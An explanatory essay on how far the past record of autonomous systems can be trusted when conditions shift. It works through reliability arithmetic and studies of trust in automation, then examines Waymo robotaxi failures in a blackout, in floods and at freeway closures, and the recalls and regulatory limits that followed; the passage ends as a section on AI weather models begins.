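# Relying on autonomous systems in unfamiliar and changing conditions

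## Reliability in known conditions and robustness beyond them

An autonomous system is a machine or computer program that carries out a task without a person directing each step. Examples include driverless taxis, rescue robots, and programs that read satellite images or operate a computer on someone's behalf. People judge such systems mainly by their past performance, which is reasonable as long as conditions stay roughly the same. A flood, an earthquake or a long power cut can change most of those conditions within an hour, often when people most need the system's help. Engineers, statisticians and psychologists have all studied how far people can rely on past performance after such a change, but they use terms that only partly overlap.

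### The basic terms

The lift in an ordinary office block will do as an example for most of them.

Reliability is the probability that a system does its task under stated conditions for a stated time or number of uses. If a lift completes 9,999 trips in 10,000 without a fault, on mains power and with no more than its rated load, its reliability under those conditions is 99.99% per trip. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter from the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, takes its definition from an international standard, which ends with the words "under given conditions". A reliability figure is incomplete without its conditions, just as a boiling point is incomplete without a pressure.

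Robustness is how far performance holds when conditions depart from the stated ones, such as when a lift's voltage dips or twelve people squeeze into a car built for ten. NIST also asks that a system in an unexpected setting keep potential harm to people low, which is a separate requirement from doing the task. In a power cut, one lift might stop between floors with its doors shut, while another sinks to the nearest floor and opens them. Both have failed to finish the trip, but the second lets its passengers out. The second lift has used a fallback, which is whatever happens when the system cannot continue, such as a safe stop, a simpler controller, or a human taking over.

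The operating domain is the set of conditions in which a system is meant and permitted to work. A lift's operating domain, for example, excludes use during a fire. Engineers call this the "operational design domain", a term that comes mostly from automated driving. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, includes limits on weather, geography, time of day and road features among the conditions. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a driverless vehicle that may run only inside a set area, in daylight, at up to 25 miles an hour. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of a draft United Nations regulation, manufacturers must describe the places, roads, weather, lighting and traffic that their system can handle. UN News (2026) reported that they must also keep monitoring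 and reporting the system's performance on real roads.

Defining a vehicle's operating domain is of little use unless the vehicle can detect when it is outside it. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* therefore asks developers to show that the vehicle can drive safely inside the domain, detect when the defined conditions no longer hold, and then reach a safe state, either by handing over to a human driver or by bringing itself to a condition of minimal risk.

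Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained or tested on and those it meets in use. For example, a lift controller in an office building might learn from years of calls to park empty cars in the lobby at half past eight, when workers arrive. If a clinic then takes over the building, and patients and staff move between floors all day, the controller will park the cars in the wrong place because it still follows the old pattern.

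Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge or data, as opposed to chance in the world. Whether a relay in a lift sticks on tomorrow's first trip is largely chance, and the maintenance log gives a decent estimate of the odds. If the building has never been through an earthquake, an earthquake is a novel condition, one that is absent from the data or very rare in it, and nobody knows how likely the lift is to work properly during one. Data from another million ordinary trips would improve the estimate for the relay but would not reduce the uncertainty about the earthquake.

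### Two error rates

Write P for the mix of situations in which a system learned and passed its tests, and Q for the mix it meets later. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, write the two errors as separate averages:

error under P = E_P[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

error under Q = E_Q[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Here X is what the system observes, Y is the right answer, f(X) is the system's answer, ℓ measures how wrong that answer is, and E is the average over the situations in P or Q. Both lines use the same system f and differ only in which situations they average over.

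A test on P measures the error rate under P, but not the error rate under Q. Two lift controllers could give the same instructions in every situation that P contains, so that no test on P, however long, could tell them apart. Yet one might do well and the other terribly in a situation that occurs only under Q. Even in situations that occur under both, the test result may not apply to Q, because the right answer to the same observation may have changed. Applying a test result from P to Q therefore requires assuming that the two are alike, or differ only in ways somebody understands. This assumption is often reasonable. If 99% of the situations in Q are just like those in P, in the same proportions and with the same right answers, the two error rates can differ by at most about one percentage point.

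Models also fail in ordinary circumstances. Cai and colleagues trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job. It was right 70% of the time there and 61% in Maryland. They also cite earlier work which found that a commercial sepsis-warning model, used by hundreds of American hospitals, performed "substantially worse" in practice than the vendor had claimed.

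A more serious case is the Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) recounts investigators' finding that the car's software recognised pedestrians very accurately in simulation but poorly when they behaved unexpectedly, by crossing the road away from a crossing or walking beside a bicycle. The paper judges machine-learning systems in general to be brittle in this way. That judgement is five years old and is weak evidence about today's systems, but the gap between the two averages doesn't depend on the technology.

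Formal approval has the same limit. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) explains that NASA qualifies each spacecraft design once. Engineers check that the design meets its requirements in the anticipated environment, with some tests at the extremes. Qualification therefore tests the design carefully under P, with a margin around it. The paper adds that nobody can fully reproduce the radiation, gravity and dust of space on the ground, so P and Q differ somewhat even before anything unexpected happens.

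### What can change between P and Q

Familiar things can turn up in new proportions, new things can appear, and familiar things can change their meaning, so that the same observation now requires a different response. Cai and colleagues built a method that divides a rise in error among these causes. To illustrate it with an invented example, we can compare the office block with the clinic, counting an error whenever someone waits more than a minute for the lift.

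| Who calls the lift | Share in office (P) | Share in clinic (Q) | Error in office | Error in clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People on foot | 90% | 30% | 2% | 6% |
| Deliveries | 10% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Hospital beds | 0% | 40% | no data | 50% |

The overall error rises 22 points, from 2.8% in the office block to 24.8% in the clinic. To compare the two on a common basis, the method constructs a third mix that gives most weight to situations frequent in both P and Q. If a type of situation has share p in P and share q in Q, its weight is proportional to pq/(p + q). Here the mix is 75% people on foot, 25% deliveries and no beds.

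Applying the office error rates to the shared mix gives an error of 4%. This is 1.2 points higher than in the office because there are now more deliveries, which were always harder. Using the clinic's error rates on the same mix raises the error by 3 points, to 7%, because the same calls can mean something different in the clinic. A burst of calls at noon, which in the office meant people going down to the lobby for lunch, now means a change of shift. The remaining 17.8 points come from moving to the clinic's real mix, and are mostly due to beds, which the controller had never handled.

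Each cause has its own remedy. If the proportions are new, it may be enough to retrain on the old data with more weight on the harder examples. If the system meets new things, it needs examples of them. Changed meaning is the hardest to fix because some of the old answers are now wrong, so somebody must collect new ones or find an additional signal that separates the old meaning from the new. Cai and colleagues concede that the line between new proportions and new things is partly arbitrary, because there is no sharp boundary between rare and unseen. Average performance can also hide large drops in some subgroups. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) starts from a similar division of the error and then searches for subgroups whose performance has dropped by more than a threshold that an expert sets beforehand.

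All of this takes place after the fact, because Cai and colleagues need at least some situations from Q for which they know the right answers, and nobody has those in the first hours of a flood. The usual substitute is to monitor the inputs for signs of change. But in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out that detecting a shift does not show how it affects the model's performance, and that the same apparent shift can come from a change in the population or a fault in the data pipeline. For example, if calls from the fourth floor suddenly stop, everyone may have left or a cable may have burned through.

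### A formula for mixed conditions

Most records mix known and novel conditions. Let a be the failure rate per use in known conditions, b the failure rate in novel ones, and q, from here on, the share of uses that fall in novel conditions. The overall failure rate is then

p = (1 − q)a + qb

As an invented example, suppose a system fails once in every 100,000 uses in known conditions and once in every five in novel conditions, and that one use in 100,000 is in novel conditions. Of a million uses, about 999,990 would be in known conditions and produce about ten failures. The other ten would be in novel conditions and produce about two. The system's overall record would be about 12 failures per million uses, which most people would call excellent.

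If a disaster makes half of all uses novel, q becomes 1/2 while a and b stay the same. The known uses add almost nothing to the failure rate p, and the novel uses add 1/2 × 1/5, so p is about 1 in 10. With no change to the system, its failure rate is now more than 8,000 times the recorded rate.

The record available in advance gives a good estimate of a but leaves large epistemic uncertainty about b, because it includes only ten uses in novel conditions. If the system never failed in novel conditions, the record would show about 10 failures per million uses; if it always failed in them, about 20. Raising b from 0 to 1/5 adds only two failures, and chance alone moves a count of ten up or down by about three. In the disaster, the same change raises the failure rate from five per million uses to one in ten. Sorting the record by conditions helps only a little, since ten novel uses are so few.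 A system with b = 1/5 gets through ten of them without a failure about 11% of the time, and a clean run of ten is still compatible with a true failure rate of about one in four.

Under this formula, a system is also robust to the extent that b stays close to a, so that a jump in q does little harm. The formula is crude because it sorts all conditions into familiar and novel and gives all novel ones a single failure rate, even though a street festival and a collapsed bridge pose very different problems for a delivery robot. A value of b estimated from everyday oddities may be far too low for an earthquake.

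### What a disaster changes at once

The formula's example raises q and keeps everything else constant. A real disaster changes at least five things at once: the inputs that reach the system, the infrastructure that supports it, the number of units in trouble, the stakes, and the available alternatives.

The theory of distribution shift describes changes in a system's inputs. Smoke, mud and darkness alter what sensors pick up, and people behave in ways they otherwise don't. Loss of infrastructure is a separate problem because it can raise a as well as q. A street that a vehicle has driven a thousand times is still familiar, but if the vehicle relies on a mobile network and the masts have no power, the old failure rate for that street no longer applies. Fallbacks often depend on the same infrastructure, since a remote operator needs a connection and a telephone.

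A fleet that performs 1,000 tasks a day at 12 failures per million tasks has one failure in about twelve weeks, which one repair crew can easily handle. At a failure rate of 1 in 10, it has a hundred failures a day. Many units may also fail at once from one cause, which engineers call correlated failure. A b of 1/5 could mean that each unit fails independently on a fifth of its novel tasks, or that every unit stops in one disaster out of five and none fails in the other four. The formula gives the same p for both cases, but the difference matters to the emergency services. It also matters when estimating reliability, because in the second case a thousand units that come through one disaster together count as a single observation.

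Whether a given p is acceptable depends on the stakes and the alternatives, which p does not measure. Being stuck in a lift for twenty minutes is normally a nuisance, but it may be fatal in a fire. If the stairs are blocked, or a reactor building is too radioactive for people, even a machine that fails one time in ten may be the best option left.

### Trust, reliance and the record

Trust is a person's or institution's expectation that a system will do its task when the outcome is uncertain, and reliance is acting on that expectation by letting the system do it. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of the field, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and separates them because other factors affect whether trust leads to reliance. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. Hobbs and colleagues mention that operators with a very high workload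 tend to rely on an automated assistant even if they don't trust it. Reliance without trust seems likely in a disaster.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" for relying too much on automation and "disuse" for neglecting or underusing it. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. They illustrate disuse with paper mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

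According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they arise when designers overlook how rare the danger is. Suppose the system in the invented example has a warning light that comes on in 99% of novel conditions and, by mistake, in 1% of known ones. If q, the share of uses in novel conditions, is 1 in 100,000, a million uses produce about ten justified warnings and 10,000 false ones, so operators would learn to ignore the light. In the disaster, where q = 1/2, 99% of the warnings are correct, but the operator may already have covered the light.

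Appropriate trust lies between misuse and disuse, and Lee and See describe it with three measures. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do; overtrust exceeds the system's capability and distrust falls short of it. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. Someone whose confidence drops only from "very high" to "high" when the failure rate rises from 12 per million to 1 in 10 has poor resolution. Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part or moment rather than to the system as a whole. It can be functional, as when a passenger trusts a lift's brakes but doubts its emergency telephone. It can also be temporal, which for Lee and See includes the adjustment people should make when a change of situation alters what the automation can do.

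A disaster is the hardest test of temporal specificity. Suppose an operator expects 12 failures per million uses, and the system fails at exactly that rate year after year. Her trust is well calibrated by any long-run test. But if it has low temporal specificity, she will expect the same rate on the day of a flood, when accuracy matters most, and will be wrong by a factor of thousands.

Researchers have not settled whether appropriate trust should match a system's overall record or its performance in the conditions at hand. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, trace the idea to the 1980s and find no single definition in use. One early study they describe compared people's reliance on a system with its reliability and looked at how trust settled, over time, towards the reliability the system had demonstrated.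 That suggests the overall record is the standard, whereas Lee and See's specificity suggests it is performance in the current conditions.

On the arithmetic alone, trust should follow performance in the conditions at hand rather than the overall record, because p in a disaster depends almost entirely on b, and the record contains almost no evidence about b. The overall record has a practical advantage, since it rests on a million uses, while the evidence about any particular emergency may rest on ten or none. Following the conditions also requires a person or device to notice that they have changed, and a person who withdraws trust at every oddity will stop using the system when it would have helped. The choice therefore depends on whether anyone can estimate b before the disaster, or recognise the jump in q soon enough to act on it, as robotaxi operators, forecasters and rescue teams have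 all had to try to do.

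## Robotaxis in a blackout, in floods and at closed roads

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs about 4,000 driverless taxis in American cities and regularly compares their crashes with those of human drivers. Its everyday record is long and very good, but between December 2025 and November 2026 its cars also encountered a large power cut, several floods and a series of closed freeway lanes. They did badly each time, and the company responded by changing its software, its operating rules or both.

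### The record on ordinary streets

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, the company calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* gives the rates behind the 82% figure as about 0.42 injury crashes per million kilometres for Waymo and 2.34 for human drivers. Over the whole distance, that is roughly 180 injury crashes for Waymo, compared with about 1,020 at the human rate.

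Serious crashes are much rarer. Waymo reports 55 fewer than expected, and if that is a 95% reduction, its cars had about three instead of 58. A count that small could be partly luck, even if the cars' true rate would produce almost nine on average, but nine would still be a reduction of about 85%.

Waymo builds its benchmark for human drivers from police reports and mileage in the areas where its cars run. Human drivers don't report every injury crash, whereas Waymo must report its own to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, so the company applies a 32% correction to the human figures. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes is still about three-quarters. The comparison counts crashes regardless of who caused them. It excludes freeways, covers cities where it rarely snows, and doesn't adjust for some differences, such as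 time of day.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body of the American car insurers, published an independent study in July 2026. It covered roughly 50 million driverless miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety* (2026). Injury crashes were 81% lower, almost the same reduction as Waymo's own figure. In Austin, however, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, according to Clubic. The study used miles from 2021 to 2024, so it supports the newer figures but does not verify them.

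Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes con* (2026) reports some other complaints from critics. One is that the comparison mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking, because it sets new cars full of expensive sensors against an average human fleet that includes many old cars. That would explain the gap without making it smaller. David Harkey, the president of the IIHS, considers the present data collection system too weak to monitor a large expansion. Even so, Waymo's cars are very likely involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would be on the city streets where the cars usually run.

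For disasters, the more important limit of the crash figures is that they include only crashes, which the federal reporting order defines as any physical contact with a vehicle, a person or property. They therefore omit a robotaxi that blocks a junction in front of a fire engine, or drives between traffic cones without touching one. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that summary safety figures can play down such rare cases and traffic jams. In Phoenix, for example, an Arizona news report, *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, found no incidents related to freeway construction in the federal crash data, although Waymo has told NHTSA of six cars that drove into freeway construction zones in the city.

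### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a system has completed n uses without a failure, and that each use fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the more surprising the clean run becomes, and statisticians usually draw the line where its chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

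p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 uses without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. This is called the "rule of three".

Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the RAND Corporation, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. At the time, about 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven on American roads. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, they would have to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 miles, or about 275 million, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

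Waymo has now driven almost exactly that distance, but the bound applies only if there have been no deaths. The federal data include a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit them. The published description doesn't attribute the crash to Waymo's software, but Kalra and Paddock's benchmark counts every death, whoever is at fault. With one death, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the required distance rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million. The human rate of 1.09 also includes freeways, which Waymo's comparison leaves out. Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately.

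The rule of three gives a much weaker bound on the failure rate in rare conditions. If a car meets some condition once per million miles, a fleet meets it 200 times in 200 million miles. Even if all 200 encounters go well, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/200, or 1.5% per encounter. To lower that bound to one in 10,000, the fleet would need 30,000 encounters without a failure, which means driving 30 billion miles. Waymo added about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, and at that pace 30 billion would take 150 years. This is also why b, the failure rate in novel conditions, is uncertain in the formula for mixed conditions.

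Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar limit by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked how long a program that has never failed is likely to go on working. Let λ be its unknown failure rate per hour, and suppose the tester begins with no reason to prefer one value of λ to another. After t hours without a failure, the plausible values of λ have the density te^(−λt). Averaging the chance of surviving another s hours, e^(−λs), over that density gives

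probability of s more clean hours = t/(t + s)

When s equals t, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for a year without failure has, on that evidence alone, an even chance of doing so for a second year. To be 99% sure of a failure-free year, a tester needs 99 failure-free years first. The paper was written with aircraft controls in mind, where the target can be one failure in a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years. Testing alone can't show that a system meets that target, so most of the confidence has to come from knowledge of how the system works.

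Both calculations assume that future use resembles past use and that the system stays the same. Waymo's software changes constantly, and in 2025 one change created a fault, which is described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that the manufacturer fills in. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses. A release of 20 August 2025 changed how they predicted other road users' intentions. After that, some cars that had stopped for a school bus classified themselves as blocking it and drove on while its red lights were still flashing. The millions of miles driven before the release offered no evidence about this fault, because the earlier software didn't have it.

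Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November 2025. Austin school district officials counted at least five more violations after the company announced the fix, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had failed. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report, says that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

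### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power failure left nearly a third of San Francisco without electricity. Traffic lights went dark on major roads, and police had to direct traffic at some junctions.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. According to Waymo's account of the day, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a car may also ask remote staff to confirm its choice before it crosses. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but requests for confirmation spiked, staff fell behind, and some cars waited for answers on streets that were already jammed. KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* describes cars that switched on their hazard lights and did not enter a junction, and others that stopped in the middle of one while drivers steered around them. Mayor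 Daniel Lurie asked Waymo's chief executive to take the cars off the streets. Waymo paused the service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves.

If all 7,000 crossings had been independent and without a failure, the rule of three would put the failure rate per crossing below about one in 2,300. But they were hardly independent, since they all took place in one city on one day. Waymo also reports how many signals its cars crossed but not how many cars stalled or how long they waited. More importantly, the weak point was the staff that all the cars relied on, and repeatedly testing one car at one dark junction could not have revealed it.

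An example with invented numbers shows why. A fleet of 300 cars has five operators, who each take one minute to answer a request, so together they can answer five a minute. On an ordinary day, each car requests help once every five hours, so the fleet makes one request a minute. In an area without power, each car requests help once every 40 minutes.

| Situation | Requests per minute at the start | Cars standing at any one time | Average time a car stands |
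|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 1 | 1 | 1 minute |
| Outage affects 30 cars | 1.65 | about 2 | 1 minute |
| Outage affects 150 cars | 4.25 | about 7 | under 2 minutes |
| Outage affects all 300 cars | 7.5 | about 100 | 20 minutes |
| The same, but each answer takes 2 minutes | 7.5 | about 200 | 80 minutes |
| All 300 affected, but cars ask half as often | 3.75 | about 5 | under 1.5 minutes |

When the traffic lights fail for all 300 cars, the cars send 7.5 requests a minute to operators who can handle five, so a queue forms. Waiting cars make no new requests, so the queue grows more slowly as it lengthens. It stops growing at 100 cars, when the 200 still moving make five requests a minute (200 ÷ 40). The operators clear five cars a minute, so each car waits about 20 minutes. If the jam also makes each case harder to judge and answers take two minutes, the operators can handle only half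 as many requests, the number of stalled cars doubles to 200, and the wait quadruples to about 80 minutes.

Small outages give almost no warning of this. The operators can keep up until the outage reaches about 185 of the 300 cars, and few passengers would notice the waits even when it affects half the fleet. On an ordinary day, fewer than one request in 200 has to wait and the operators are idle four-fifths of the time, so a manager might reasonably wonder whether five operators are too many. The short waits in small outages fit Waymo's remark that its confirmation procedure had worked in them.

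Waymo's main fix was to send its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. If the cars then request confirmation less often, this has the effect shown in the last row of the table. The drawback is that they make more decisions without the confirmations, which the company had introduced as a precaution. Waymo also promised better emergency planning with the city and updated training for first responders. Hiring more operators would help too, but a staff large enough for the worst day of the decade would be idle on nearly every other day.

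Other companies have also had groups of cars stop at once. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reports that at least a hundred robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu halted in traffic in one city in April 2026. California's new rules for autonomous vehicles partly address this problem. According to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, companies must answer calls from police and firefighters within 30 seconds, and emergency officials may tell a company to direct its fleet out of an area within two minutes. A company whose cars wait 20 minutes for permission to move could not comply, so the rule in effect requires either spare operators or cars that can clear a road without help.

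### Floods

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles an hour. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The car responded wrongly to a hazard it had detected, so better detection of unusual conditions would not have been enough.

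Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. Such a recall is a formal admission of a safety defect and a plan to fix it. The cars need not return to a workshop, because Waymo owns them and can change their software and maps itself. On the day of the incident, the company had already used weather rules and map changes to stop its cars from driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. This interim remedy reduced the cars' operating domain but did not change what they would do on meeting deep water. The permanent remedy was still in development. NHTSA replied that Waymo had to amend its report because it lacked a description of a remedy.

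About a month later, after several inches of rain, another Waymo car stopped in Atlanta in water almost up to its headlights. Waymo then suspended service in six cities, according to Semafor. The interim remedy had not been enough, probably because the street was too slow to fall under the restriction on faster roads, or because it was a faster road and the weather rules or maps did not account for the flood.

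The next large test came in San Francisco on 18 November, when downtown received 2.31 inches of rain, the most for that date since 1918, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Waymo had followed the storm for hours and reduced its fleet beforehand, but kept some cars running until about 11 a.m. The mayor said that at least five of them stopped in flooded streets. One passenger sat in a flooded junction for half an hour before staff remotely steered the car to the right-hand lane. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* describes one car that blocked traffic at a flooded junction and another that was disabled on a flooded boulevard.

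In San Antonio the car had driven into the water. In San Francisco at least some cars seem to have stopped to avoid driving through it, although the exact cause is unclear from the reports. Stopping is the better mistake for a passenger, but it may be the worse one for an ambulance on the same street. Engineers usually judge a safe stop by the risk to the car and the people near it. A car stopped in shallow water with its lights flashing does well by that measure, but five cars stopped at busy junctions during an emergency do not.

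Five days later Waymo stopped its service at four in the morning, before the next storm arrived. *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes the company: "Operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads." Waymo had also paused during a flash-flood warning on 25 December 2025. Stopping before the rain is its most dependable response to flooding, because it doesn't require a car to judge the depth of water or an operator to be free. A pause disrupts the city little when the mayor is already asking residents to avoid unnecessary travel, but the same policy wouldn't work for a machine meant to operate in floods.

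### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began taking passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, and later in Miami and Austin. Road works soon caused problems. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the events up to July, and Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU. tras el ingreso de 11* (2026) covers those of the autumn.

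| Dates in 2026 | What the cars did | What Waymo or the regulator did next |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had measures to improve the response to closures |
| 18 May | Seven drove between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area | Waymo stopped freeway driving, recalled 3,871 vehicles, installed new software from 16 June and returned from 25 June |
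| 1 October to 6 November | Eight entered closed freeway lanes | Waymo narrowed its operating domain to reduce encounters with closures |
| 9 November | Three more entered closed lanes | California banned driverless cars of Waymo from its freeways on 11 November; Waymo stopped freeway service everywhere and recalled about 4,500 vehicles |

Waymo attributed the spring incidents to two faults. Some cars failed to recognise the construction zone, and the software gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, so a car might drive between cones to avoid something the software ranked as worse. The June update changed that ranking, improved recognition of construction zones and made cars slow down when they might be inside one. Waymo also prepared its remote staff to give more help to cars that had already entered one.

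The update didn't work well enough. On 5 November three cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The operating domain was narrowed on 6 November, but more incursions followed three days later. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits for driverless cars, said the November incidents came after Waymo's corrective actions and despite an earlier restriction. It called the driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety", as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports.

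The failures also clustered in time. If the eight autumn incidents include the three near Burlingame, as seems likely, 18 of the 24 incursions in the table happened on four days. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake when they meet the same arrangement of cones, whereas human drivers' mistakes at a confusing closure vary. A hundred cars passing the same closure correctly are therefore little more evidence that the software can handle closures than one car doing so.

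A second incident also influenced the DMV's decision. On 6 November a Waymo car tried to overtake California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With* that in this manoeuvre, called a traffic break, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass, usually so that debris or a crash ahead can be cleared. Hogan was confused by his first one, but slowed down and stayed behind the police car. Most drivers can work out what the officer wants without having learned a rule for it.

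Waymo's cars had a related problem with officers directing traffic by hand. In one collision, a car had obeyed an officer's signal before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating its software for such situations on 6 November 2026 and filed a recall on 19 November, along with the one for closed lanes. Hand signals, which are rare on ordinary days, are common in disasters such as the blackout eleven months earlier, when police directed traffic by hand across San Francisco.

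### Limits on where the cars may drive

California treats the operating domain as a condition of the permit, and can widen or narrow it. On 21 November 2025 the DMV allowed Waymo to expand to further parts of the state, including San Diego and Sacramento, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*. In August 2026 a second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, approved the passenger safety plan for the larger domain in its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). The ban of 11 November then removed every freeway in the state from the domain. The DMV can also take the harsher step of withdrawing permits. Waymo's competitor Cruise lost both its permit to carry passengers and its permit to test without a driver, as the California State Assembly records. Narrowing the domain instead stops the particular danger and leaves the rest of the service running.

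Some limits are much easier to enforce than others. A freeway ban is simple because freeways are fixed and Waymo can take them off the map. A ban on flooded roads depends on forecasts, which can miss a street. A ban on closed lanes is harder still, because Waymo must either know of every closure in advance or rely on the car to recognise one, which the cars had already failed to do. This probably explains why the narrow limit of 6 November failed within days, and it is a good argument for the broad freeway ban that replaced it. However, the broad ban also keeps cars off thousands of miles of freeway where they may drive well.

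California's new rules let officials declare a temporary emergency zone that autonomous cars must stay out of, or leave if they are already inside, Sierra Daily News reports. The car then doesn't have to recognise the disaster itself, but it still needs working communications and a clear route out.

To resume driverless freeway rides, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. The DMV has published no numerical standard for this, but the rule of three gives a rough estimate of the testing needed. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 encounters with a closure leads to an incursion, Waymo would need 3,000 encounters without one, spread across many different closures because of the clustering. The company is continuing its freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel,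 according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). This is a sensible way to collect encounters, since the specialist can step in before a mistake endangers a road crew.

### Whether the record and the ban are compatible

Waymo answers that its freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and that its cars still safely make more than half a million trips a week on surface streets. It told Engadget that the November recalls were "standard steps" in its approach to safety (*Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*). Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, quotes the company's phrase "largely isolated incidents" and notes that Waymo has relied on the 95% and 82% figures in earlier disputes.

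Those figures can be correct and the ban still justified. They compare injury crashes on surface streets, while the ban concerns closed freeway lanes, so the two barely overlap. The overall injury figure would also change little even if the incursions had been far more harmful. Suppose, contrary to fact, that all 24 had injured somebody. Adding them to the roughly 180 injury crashes in Waymo's record would lower the reduction from 82% to about 80%. If all 24 injuries had been serious, the 95% reduction in serious crashes would drop to a little over 50%, but only after many road workers had been hospitalized.

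Waymo reports no collisions in the eleven incursions of October and November, but eleven events are also too few to rule out a high collision rate. The exact 95% upper bound, which is more accurate than 3/n for so few events, is 24% per incursion. The actual rate may be much lower, because the cars are good at avoiding whatever they detect. But road crews working behind cones rely on traffic staying out, and the DMV had seen two rounds of corrections fail to keep the cars out.

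A better argument for Waymo, which its public statements barely mention, is that people who can't take a robotaxi on the freeway will often ride with a human driver instead, and human drivers enter work zones too. If Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers is as large on freeways as it is in the city, a long ban could cause more injuries than it prevents. Judging that would require crash rates for Waymo and for human drivers on the same freeways, and a count of the closures that each passed without trouble. Waymo's safety comparison includes neither, so the 82% and 95% figures don't yet show that this argument is right.

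## AI weather models and record-breaking events

Weather forecasters can study rare conditions more easily than robotaxi operators can, because they can check every forecast against the actual weather within days and test new models on decades of archived weather. AI weather models now match or beat older methods on ordinary days. In 2026, several teams tested whether the models stay reliable in weather more extreme than anything in the archive. The teams reached opposing conclusions, even though they relied partly on the same forecasts.

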